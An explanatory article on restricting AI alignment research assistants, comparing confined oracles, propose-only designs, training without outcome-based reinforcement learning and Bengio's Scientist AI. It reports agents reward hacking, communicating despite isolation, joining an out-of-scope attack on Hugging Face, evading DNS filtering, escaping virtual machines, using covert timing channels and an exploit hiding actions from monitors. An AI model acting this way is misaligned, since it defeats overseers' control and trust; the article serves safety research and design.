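# Proposals to restore oracle-style restrictions on AI alignment research assistants

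## What a restricted research assistant is and why restrictions are being proposed again

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. AI systems now contribute to this research by suggesting ideas, writing code and, at some laboratories, running whole experiments without a person involved at each step. A restricted research assistant is an AI used for safety research whose developers deliberately limit its training, actions or scope. They do this to get its help without handing the work to a system that might pursue its own goals. The idea predates today's language models. It became less popular when laboratories turned to autonomous agents, but several researchers are now proposing it again.

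### One project, stage by stage

A research team might want to know whether a training method makes a language model less deceptive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied this question for deception and nine other kinds of misbehaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They count a model as deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false.

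The MASK benchmark tests whether a model will say something other than what it privately knows. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), testers first elicit what the model believes, then press it to lie and check whether it contradicts that belief. The benchmark has over 1,500 examples. In one type, private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. A model that gets a fact wrong both times is mistaken rather than deceptive, and progress on one fault need not bring progress on the other. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that the highly capable models of the time tended to answer over 70% of the belief questions correctly but were not necessarily more honest as a result.

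The deception project starts with an idea, such as fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on conversations in which a speaker under pressure sticks to the facts. Someone then implements the idea by writing the training program, assembling the conversations and settling details such as how strongly each example should change the model. The experiment itself consists of training the model and testing it on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues allow about 30 minutes of training on a single data-centre chip, which is enough because the model they use for deception is small.

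In the analysis stage the team works out how much the method helped. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untouched model's score and a perfect score of 1. Raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. A method that leaves any benchmark score unchanged therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

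Finally, the team tests the method on a benchmark not used to develop it, on longer simulated conversations and on a larger model. The team also tests general ability, because a model can learn to tell fewer lies by saying nothing of substance. Chen and colleagues reject any method that clearly lowers the model's results in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

People usually repeat this loop many times, and Chen and colleagues name researcher time as the bottleneck. Their example is also fairly tidy. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that researchers can judge by a single number, work that they can judge as ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, which they must judge mostly by thinking it through. The deception project belongs mostly to the first two categories. Whether good behaviour on today's benchmarks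 is evidence of how a far more capable model would behave is closer to a conceptual question, which no scoring formula can settle.

### Oracles, tools and agents

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on how to use and control oracles, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle on the deception project could say which of five training methods looked most promising, but it would then do nothing until it was asked another question.

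"Tool" is a looser word, meaning software that a person applies to a task and whose output that person uses or discards. Statistics packages are tools, and so is a language model that turns a researcher's description into code. The word causes some confusion because engineers also speak of "tool use" when the model itself calls a search engine or runs a program. A model that has many such tools is less of a tool in the original sense.

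An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. On the deception project it would pick a method, write and run the code, read the scores and decide what to try next. Agency comes in degrees. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break it into three components:

- affordances, the range of actions open to a system;
- goal-directedness, its capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another;
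- intelligence, its ability to learn, remember and reason.

A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk.

Confining an oracle reduces its affordances without eliminating them, and it does not change the oracle's goal-directedness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system in a sealed computer environment can still influence the world through the people who read its output. An oracle with goals could choose its answers for their effect on those people. This possibility is the main reason some newer proposals start with training and treat the interface as secondary.

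### Where unwanted goals might come from

Developers train the leading language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of human text and picks up most of its knowledge. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is called outcome-based when the score depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests.

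In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio describes three uses of reinforcement learning. Developers use it on problems with checkable answers to teach models to write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. They use it on tasks that involve software or other people to teach models to act. They also use it to reward conduct that human raters approve of, which rewards flattery when raters like being flattered.

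A score on the final result doesn't show how the model achieved it. This allows reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a harmless case in which an agent was supposed to get a model to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answers. On the deception project, a reward hacker could train the model on imitations of the benchmark's questions. The score would rise, but the model might remain just as deceptive elsewhere. Chen and colleagues caught some of their agents building training data of this kind.

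Bengio argues more broadly that a system trained with rewards goes on behaving after training as if the rewards were still coming. He therefore predicts how a more capable system would behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place. Such a goal-seeker would find it useful to keep operating and to gain control over its surroundings, whatever its final goal. He says that words like "seek" are shorthand for observable behaviour and that his causal account is a set of hypotheses. He also attributes some of the goal-seeking to pretraining, because the people who wrote the text had goals and a model that imitates their writing picks up the patterns. If he is right, dropping reinforcement learning would remove only one source of goal-seeking.

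### From the oracle to the automated researcher

The older plan was to build a confined oracle first and ask it questions, including how to make more powerful systems safe. People would do everything else. Even those who studied the plan closely were wary of it, and *Thinking inside the box* found considerable challenges in every control method it examined.

A different plan took over in the early 2020s. Carlsmith traces it to Jan Leike's 2022 proposal for a "minimum viable product" in alignment, an AI just good enough to take over the research. Leike went on to co-lead OpenAI's alignment work, and the company adopted the plan in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale. It gave itself four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. By 2026 Anthropic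 had agents that proposed, ran and analysed alignment experiments themselves.

The case for this plan is mostly about time. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and in the other, it speeds up the work of making AI safe. If the first loop starts while the second still depends on human experts, who are slow and scarce, they will run out of time. He adds that a safe AI researcher at the level of the best humans should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and is probably much easier, so it makes sense to aim for the researcher first. He thinks the plan could still fail, because the AI might produce work that nobody can evaluate properly, or it might scheme by sabotaging research or holding back its best ideas.

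This is a strong argument for using AI labour but a weaker one for using agents in particular. Carlsmith wants AI to do the cognitive work of alignment research, much of which consists of having ideas, criticising them and interpreting results. Whether the system that does this work must also have access to the computing cluster is a separate question, and the proposals to bring back restrictions depend on this distinction.

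### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents at several laboratories acted outside the scope that their developers had authorised. In one case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on the attack on 26 August, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises them for a general audience. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising in their reasoning that it was out of scope. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them. METR warns that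 it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the transcript analysis.

One view is that the isolation was faulty and the remedy is better isolation. Another is that the agents looked for gaps because their training had rewarded results, and that more capable agents will find gaps in better isolation too. Bengio takes the second view, and expects such behaviour to grow more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change the principles by which they train their most advanced models. He is also a leading author of one of the proposed alternatives, so he is not a neutral judge. The METR findings are consistent with both views. They establish what the agents did and some of their reasoning at the time, but an investigation of one week's transcripts can't show which part of the training was responsible.

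### Four things a restriction can limit

A developer who wants a safer research assistant can limit how the system is trained, what it can do, what subjects it covers, or who runs the experiments.

Training restrictions are meant to keep goals from forming. The most ambitious example is Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the Predictor never receive training feedback from the effects of its own answers. A less drastic option is process supervision, which rewards each step of the work that is judged sound, regardless of the result. Developers could also avoid models that learned to reason through outcome-based training.

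Interface restrictions apply to the finished system, however it was trained. They include cutting off internet access, forbidding code execution and allowing only text answers. The classic oracle has only interface restrictions.

Limits on subject matter are harder to apply to alignment research than to most fields. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that keeping a system's knowledge narrow would make it less dangerous, which is easy to picture for an assistant that works on protein structures. An assistant on the deception project could do its work without knowing the laboratory's security arrangements, but hardly without knowing about deception. Carlsmith devotes an appendix to the worry that alignment research may draw AIs into too many dangerous topics.

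The last kind of limit concerns who runs the experiments. A propose-only assistant suggests hypotheses or experiments, and people choose which to pursue and run the experiments themselves. This limit overlaps with an interface restriction but is not the same. An assistant might be allowed to run code to analyse old results but not to decide which new model gets trained. Conversely, if staff run whatever a text-only system writes, the system is effectively running the project.

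| Design | Training | Actions | Subjects | Who runs the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined oracle | No special limit | Answers only | No special limit | People |
| Scientist AI | No feedback from the effects of its answers | Narrow | Filters proposed for public users | People |
| Process-supervised assistant | Rewards for sound steps | No special limit | No special limit | Either |
| Model without outcome-trained reasoning | No outcome-based reinforcement learning for reasoning | No special limit | No special limit | Either |
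| Narrow assistant | Knowledge of one field, in some versions | No special limit | One field | Either |
| Propose-only assistant | No special limit | Suggestions | No special limit | People |
| Automated alignment researcher | Ordinary | Sandbox and automated checks | The assigned problem | The agent |

As the bottom row suggests, even the less restricted option usually includes some limits. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, could not train a model until an automated monitor had approved their code, and the operating system blocked their access to the final test data.

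One kind of restriction cannot always replace another. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a goal-free question-answerer into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out its answer, and telling it what happened. A scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model and passes on its outputs, could do the same automatically. A training restriction therefore also needs some control over how people connect the system to the world, and an interface restriction is more reassuring when there is reason to think the system has no goals.

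The limits also slow the work at different points. Process supervision may let an assistant run experiments all night, while a propose-only rule requires a person in every round, and there can be many rounds. For deception alone, Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 163 training methods, and under such a rule a person would have had to reject or start each one.

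## Limiting what a system can do versus training it without goals

Most of the disagreement about restricted assistants is over whether to limit what a finished system can do or to change how it learns. An interface restriction limits a finished system's inputs, outputs and connections without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Staff can impose one in an afternoon by disconnecting the system from the internet or deleting the code that runs the model's commands, and can lift it just as quickly.

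A training restriction governs the signal that adjusts a model's weights, so imposing one on a finished model requires training it again. Reconnecting a network cable doesn't undo the restriction, but anyone who holds the weights might be able to undo it by training the model further.

Two scoring rules show the difference in signal. Suppose a model takes a series of steps that ends in some final state of affairs, s. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores the whole series by its end:

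score = R(s)

A predictor that learns from records gets a score for each statement. If it gives a statement probability p, then

score = log p if the statement is true, and log(1 − p) if it is false.

On the deception project, R(s) might be the closed fraction on the MASK benchmark, so anything that changes the benchmark result changes the score. The predictor's record states whether some past method worked, and the predictor's answers cannot change it. Bengio and colleagues draw the same contrast in their 2025 paper between an agent that maximises reward by changing the world to raise its score and their proposed system, which changes only its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data.

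Crossing the two restrictions gives four combinations.

| | Free to act | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-based training** | Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran the deception experiments | A reasoning model in a chat window with no tools |
| **No outcome-based training** | A purely pretrained language model that a scaffold connects to a command line | Scientist AI |

The table makes both distinctions look sharper than they are. Training on school mathematics with a program that checks the answers is outcome-based, but the score depends on very little of the world beyond the model's output. Training a system to raise a company's share price over several years would make the score depend on much more of the world, and would be much more likely to produce a capable goal-seeker. The bottom row also doesn't guarantee goal-free behaviour, since a pretrained language model imitates people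 who had goals.

### Why an interface restriction may not be enough

Suppose a laboratory rewards a model for results during training and then allows it only to answer questions. Training may have left the model with a tendency to produce whatever output leads to the rewarded result. The model could still influence events through its readers, who have computers, budgets and authority, and usually intend to act on its answers.

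Even a goal that seems harmless could make such an oracle dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do better by making the world more predictable.

Suppose the assistant on the deception project was trained with a reward whenever a team's benchmark score rose. The staff ask it which of five methods to try on the larger model, and one of the five trains the model on close imitations of the benchmark's questions. The assistant recommends that method with a plausible rationale. The staff then carry out the reward hack themselves, so the assistant never breaks the text-only rule.

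The rule still removes a good deal of risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran commands to do it, which a system that only returns text cannot do. Someone also reads every recommendation and may notice that the proposed training data look suspiciously like the test. That protection depends on the reader understanding the answer and taking the time to check it.

Some harmful answers would pass a careful check. Suppose the team needs software to store its results, and two respectable packages would work, but one has weaker security. An assistant with a hidden preference could always recommend the weaker one and give true reasons for it. A partial remedy is to generate many acceptable plans and choose one at random, so that a hidden preference has less effect on which plan is chosen. This helps little if most of the acceptable plans share the same weakness.

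An older online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, includes an extreme example of an answer selected for its effect. A system that must rid a patient of a disease gives a prognosis so frightening that the patient dies, which eliminates the disease. One participant replied that an agent works this way, whereas a tool would tend to search for an answer separately from choosing how to present it. The same participant was less confident that developers would build almost all powerful systems that way. A rule about the chat window can't create this separation because it concerns how a system arrives at its answers.

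### How a predictor without goals can become part of an agent

The opposite arrangement puts a predictor with no preference about the world inside a scaffold that contains a goal, X. In each round the scaffold carries out the action that the predictor considers most likely to lead to X. Where h is the history so far and a is a possible action,

next action = the a that maximises P(X | h, a).

The scaffold supplies the goal that the predictor lacks, and the combination behaves as an agent. Keeping the predictor's weights fixed doesn't prevent this, because the growing history lets the combination respond to what has happened.

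In the deception project, X could be "the method closes at least half the gap on MASK". The predictor might give X a probability of 0.3 if the model is fine-tuned on conversations in which speakers stick to the facts, and 0.9 if it is trained on imitations of the benchmark's questions. Even if both estimates were accurate, the scaffold would then run the second method. This is a reward hack, even though nobody trained the predictor on rewards, because the programmer asked for a higher benchmark score when the team wanted a more honest model.

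Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of reward-seeking agents, because choosing plans with a high probability of success may resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search for plans may also turn up loopholes in those rules. They propose using another instance of the same predictor to estimate the harm from a question or answer and block it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. They also call for legislation and international treaties, because technical measures alone can't prevent misuse.

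A team is still better placed with the predictor than with the outcome-trained assistant. It can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the imitation method would also reduce lying in conversations that look nothing like the benchmark. If the predictor's training worked as intended, nothing in it favours a false answer, so an error would come from ignorance. If the team asked the outcome-trained assistant the same question, it would again be unsure of the motive behind the answer. The predictor's advantage disappears if the scaffold runs unattended and nobody asks such questions.

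### The pillars of agency

The paper builds its account of agency on frameworks by the researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Choice connects its three "pillars" of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. More affordances give a system more possible actions, and more intelligence allows finer choices among them. Goal-directedness is a choice of what to value, and the paper calls this choice arbitrary because a system could just as well have the opposite goal.

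A chess program counts as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score above is not goal-directed, because it scores best when it reports the probability that the evidence supports. The authors add that a classifier does have a preference if it artificially gives one class twice the weight.

A short calculation shows what the extra weight does. Suppose a predictor earns 2 log q when a method works and log(1 − q) when it fails, where q is the probability it reports. If the true probability is p, its expected score is highest at

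q = 2p / (1 + p).

A laboratory could accidentally train a system to overstate a method's chance of working, for example by penalizing it more for missing a method that works than for endorsing one that fails. The system might then report a probability of about 0.67 for a method with an even chance of working.

According to the paper, goal-directedness also requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of what it values to pursue it. Situational awareness, a system's working knowledge of its place in the world, draws on all three pillars. The design therefore has the system answer each question separately and keep no memory of earlier interactions with the world.

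Bengio and colleagues hold that eliminating any one of intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness would deal with most kinds of loss of control. They aim to eliminate goal-directedness and also keep affordances very limited. They do not limit intelligence, since a research assistant needs it, although they discuss narrow systems as a separate option.

The stated reason for using both approaches is redundancy. Agency comes in degrees, so a developer can't be sure of having completely removed either the system's ability to act or its goals. The predictor can still affect the world by influencing its users, and imperfect training may leave it with some unintended preference.

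Even a perfectly accurate predictor could influence what it predicts. Suppose the staff ask how likely they are to adopt one of the five methods, and they tend to follow the predictor's lead. A reply of 90% would lead them to adopt it, and a reply of 10% to drop it. Either reply would fit what they then did, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should give. The paper treats such self-fulfilling predictions as a risk even for a system that only predicts. Limiting the questions people may ask would reduce that risk, whatever the training had achieved.

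### Does training or use make a system an agent?

Some readers thought the paper drew too sharp a line by calling its design "non-agentic". One critic observed that a model trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player if somebody called its outputs moves, even though nothing inside it had changed. Likewise, a language model is "merely" predicting the next piece of text. A harmless-sounding description is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave. The critic also doubted that a powerful generator of hypotheses about the world would lack situational awareness, since it would probably form hypotheses about itself.

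Defenders answered that an oracle differs from a powerful agent in how it is trained. In their view, a powerful agent is worrying because training has selected its outputs to bring about certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them, so its outputs must depend on how people will respond. An oracle that works as specified gives the true answer regardless of what people plan to do with it.

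A team could test this on the deception project by telling the assistant in one session that staff will carry out its recommendation without review, and in another that they will file it unread. A predictor should rank the five methods the same way both times. If the rankings differ by more than chance, the assistant's expectation of how its answer will be used is affecting the answer. Matching rankings would be weaker evidence that the assistant is a predictor, because a capable goal-seeker might recognise the test.

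By the end, both sides accepted that agency is a matter of degree and that a scaffold can create it. They still disagreed about how dangerous it is to ask an oracle for a plan and follow it. If a robot's owner asks which code to install and then installs whatever the oracle recommends, much depends on how the question defined success.

Training that discourages agency may need more computing power to produce an equally useful system, and the additional training might bring some agency back. Nobody in the exchange had a way to calculate the net effect.

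Much of this dispute comes from using the word "agent" both for a model and for everything people build around it. Training largely determines whether the model's answers depend on their consequences. But connecting the model to tools, users and a goal can make the whole system an agent, however the model was trained. Certifying the model would therefore provide little assurance if a laboratory ran it in an unattended loop.

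### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even a sound restriction may not last if removing it makes the system more useful. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to informing people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act.

The economic argument is that if a person has to approve and carry out every action, the work goes at that person's pace. An agent can divide a problem into smaller ones and keep working overnight.

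Gwern makes a broader claim about intelligence, that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, meaning that solving them well involves making decisions and learning from the results. Choosing which data to examine or which calculation to run next is an action. On the deception project, the result of the tenth experiment should influence the choice of the eleventh. A system that has learned from many such sequences may choose better than one that has only read about them.

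Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the early oracle proposals, describes a different route in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. A team with three researchers and 163 methods to test could get this advice from an honest assistant with no goals, and although the team could decline, it would know what it was giving up.

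*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers can't keep AIs docile just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. This example can't show whether a different kind of training would have produced an equally effective model without the behaviour. The page also says that laboratories build agents because their users want them.

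Laboratories' own researchers evidently want agents too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of that rise may reflect a pause in tool use late in September. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. When asked separately about staff, they offered 40% of their team's headcount.

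These hypothetical trades compared having the agents with losing them. A researcher who could keep a very good text-only assistant might offer much less for the agents. Still, a laboratory that imposes a propose-only rule should expect strong pressure from its staff to relax it.

One of several replies to Gwern is that most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict large bodies of existing data, so a non-agentic model could do the difficult thinking and leave a small amount of acting to something else. This reply was stronger before laboratories began to use reinforcement learning heavily to teach reasoning. Bengio and colleagues make a related argument that, in science, a system can design good experiments from its probability estimates without having learned to act as an agent.

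Another reply is that an assistant can do more than give advice without being completely autonomous. Automated trading systems act faster than any person could supervise, but they can make only a narrow set of permitted trades. An alignment assistant could similarly choose its own training examples or adjust an experiment's settings without having access to the internet. Most of Gwern's efficiency argument is compatible with such an assistant. The argument counts much more against a strict oracle than against restrictions in general, and it predicts that developers will be tempted to allow more autonomy but doesn't show that they must.

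### OpenAI's pause of tool use in September 2026

OpenAI briefly imposed a severe interface restriction on its own research. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what led to it. On 20 September, an internal model in training was working on a task that involved identifying a person mentioned in a blog. The model exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, to consult an outside chatbot without authorisation.

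Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The company then paused training, evaluation and inference (running an already trained model) with tool use, which it defined broadly, for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* also connects the pause with the chatbot incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts it in the context of earlier behaviour towards government websites and counts it as the company's second pause in three months. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. OpenAI says meeting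 its higher security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The September measure changed what the models could do but did not alter their earlier training. Its wording suggests that staff could still ask the same models questions without giving them tools. If so, OpenAI's most capable systems were nearly confined oracles during the pause.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restriction that replaced the pause is much looser than an oracle's. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code. They work in an "offline world"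 of stored web pages, and only authorised agents may communicate. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. The new rules cover its research environments but not customer products, and the research network keeps some outside connections it needs to operate.

Before resuming, OpenAI had other AI agents look for ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still provided limited internet access, Business Standard reports. According to Engadget, some escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and agents found a way to communicate by manipulating a processor's temporary memory and timing how long data took to load. Exame notes that researchers had given the agents code and hints, so the exercise doesn't show how often an unaided agent would succeed.

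In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

A text-only rule would have closed most of these escape routes, because they depended on running code or using a network. OpenAI chose to keep its agents and isolate the environments they run in, and it continues to train with reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that future models may find other gaps. The internet ban is to remain until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI didn't specify in its October announcement which improvements that would require.

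## Scientist AI: a predictor built to help researchers

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI as an alternative to isolating agents. The two main versions of the design are a broad plan from 2025 and a mathematical account of its central component from July 2026.

### From a world model to a Predictor

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI, without equations, as a system with two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain a body of observations, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A user who doubted an answer could ask for the justification of any step. They expected more computing power to make the system safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

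The 2026 version is narrower and more exact. Bengio and colleagues now define one Predictor, called Q, and an Explainer that gives it intermediate statements. The theories are now causal models, programs that specify how each fact depends on others. Q's answers should average over all the causal models that fit the evidence, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

The 2026 paper also formally defines the ban on training feedback from the system's own answers, under the name "consequence invariance". LawZero could still record the consequences of an answer and use the record as ordinary evidence in a new training run.

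The safety claim has also narrowed since 2025, when the proposal presented the whole system as trustworthy and safe by design. The 2026 safety argument covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It leaves out misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

### Recording who claimed what

Ordinary language models learn from raw text, in which measurements, guesses, jokes and lies all look alike. Scientist AI's first stage, contextualisation, rewrites each source as statements that are either true or false. For example, "Hello!" has no truth value, so it becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which does.

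Each record is then marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Most ordinary sources, including most published theories, are marked as communication acts.

Suppose a paper reports that fine-tuning on truthful conversations makes a model lie less in general, and not only on the MASK benchmark (claim X). The dataset would include X only as an attributed statement, such as "Paper A stated in March 2026 that X", which is true even if the paper is wrong. X itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth the system has to infer.

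Three blog posts that repeat the paper would add three more communication acts but may add little evidence. A causal model in which the bloggers read the paper can explain all three posts without assuming any further experiment.

The team's own results, by contrast, go in as facts. If its scoring program returns 0.7, it is a fact that the program returned 0.7, even if the method got that score by reward hacking. Correct labelling therefore doesn't protect against misleading measurements, and the system would still have to work out what the 0.7 means.

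Contextualisation is also the authors' main answer to the worry that a model picks up goals from human text. A story in which a machine pleads not to be switched off becomes a record that somebody wrote such a story. Likewise, a hidden instruction on a web page to ignore earlier instructions becomes a record of what a source said. The authors expect this to partly protect against such attacks, but not against an attacker who corrupts the contextualising software or a large part of the data.

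In 2025 the researchers already wanted a system that explains human behaviour instead of imitating it. The 2026 paper turns that aim into a rule about the format of the data, but it doesn't provide an algorithm that follows the rule. Someone still has to write software that can identify who is claiming what in each passage of an enormous body of text.

Because the rule allows Q to train only on contextualised data, LawZero can't start from an existing language model and has to teach Q language from the beginning, which is expensive. The paper does say that experiments fine-tuning an existing model with the method could be useful as evidence on whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

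### From evidence to a probability

A prior is the probability of a statement before seeing the data, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose the prior for X is 0.2, because most training methods that look promising turn out not to generalise. If X is true, a paper like Paper A would appear with probability 0.6. If X is false, one might still appear with probability 0.15, perhaps because its authors missed a reward hack. Bayes' rule then gives

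P(X | paper) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5.

The same calculation is easier in odds, which are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. X starts at odds of 1 to 4. The paper is four times as likely to appear if X is true than if it is false, so the odds are multiplied by four and become 1 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and using them turns the multiplication into addition: −1.39 + 1.39 = 0.

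The team runs a small test of its own and gets a result that is three times as likely if X is true as if X is false. The odds of X rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 and log-odds of 1.10. If somebody had entered X in the dataset as a fact, its probability would have been 1 from the start and the test could not have changed it.

Scientist AI is meant to do this for every statement it can express. The prior, P_0, covers causal models of the whole world and could, for example, favour those with shorter descriptions. Conditioning it on the dataset D_n, which holds n records, gives the posterior:

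P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement someone asks about and x is the context they assume. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so Q(y | x) approximates it. Training lowers a penalty that reaches zero only when Q matches P_n on every query. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, and more data changes P_n.

Honesty has a specialised meaning here. An honest answer depends on the prior, the data and the kinds of model the system can represent, not on the answer's effects. It can still be wrong. If every published paper on a training method shares the same undetected flaw, P_n may assign high probability to false claims about the method, and Q will then do the same. The paper also leaves for future work the problem of approximating P_n efficiently, which must be solved before the system can be of practical use.

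### How the Explainer improves an answer

Q can answer a question directly, in one pass through a neural network. The authors compare this to intuition, which is quick but can be incoherent in unfamiliar cases. Q can also answer through the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes statements relevant to the question. Q estimates how likely those statements are, samples whether each is true or false, and then estimates the answer in each sampled case. The final probability is the average over K samples:

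Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)]

Each z is a set of intermediate statements with sampled truth values. It resembles a chain of thought, except that Q must assign a probability to every statement.

On the deception project, a researcher might ask about y, "this method will close at least half the gap on an unseen benchmark when we apply it to the larger model". Because the records include a paper that asserts X, the design requires the Explainer to put X among its intermediate statements. Suppose Q gives X a probability of 0.75, and gives y a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. Over many samples the average comes to

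0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475.

The researcher gets back a probability of about 48%, with X shown as part of the explanation. This is more useful than the number alone because it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether the method works beyond MASK, and that a method that does work beyond MASK may still fail on the larger model.

The requirement to include X also matters during training. In many fields the data consist almost entirely of claims, and a model could fit them by learning who tends to say what. Having to estimate X each time gives Q practice in judging whether claims are true.

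It is less certain that Q would learn to treat X as a question about the world rather than as something closer to "what experts say about X". The authors assume that factual explanations will prevail because one fact can account for many scattered claims. They propose checking this by asking closely matched questions, such as whether X is true and whether a particular author asserted X, and by testing whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Alignment research would be a hard case, since researchers disagree about what words like "deceptive" mean when applied to a model.

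### What the scaffold releases

Q itself always produces a probability. The scaffold decides whether anyone receives that probability, and it has two checks to make first.

One check deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of adopting the method by December if it hears no forecast, and announcing a forecast of q raises the chance to 0.2 + 0.5q. Announcing 20% would make the true figure 30%. Announcing 40% would make it 40%, so that is the forecast that remains correct once people have seen it. The 2026 paper expresses the condition as

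q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" marks an intervention, which means that Q treats the released number as a cause of later events and not as evidence about earlier ones. In 2025 the same researchers had suggested a different remedy, predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence. In this example that method would give 20%, which stops being accurate once someone announces it. The newer method gives a figure that stays accurate, but announcing it doubles the chance of adoption. If several numbers satisfy the condition, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

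The other check is the guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, H, and Q estimates its probability both if the scaffold releases the answer and if it abstains. With c standing for the context, which may include earlier queries, the guardrail calculates

excess = log-odds of Q(H | c, release) − log-odds of Q(H | c, abstain)

and treats a negative result as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold returns "no prediction". The figures below use an illustrative threshold of 0.5.

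| Chance of harm if it abstains | Chance of harm if it releases | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.01 | Release |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withhold |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

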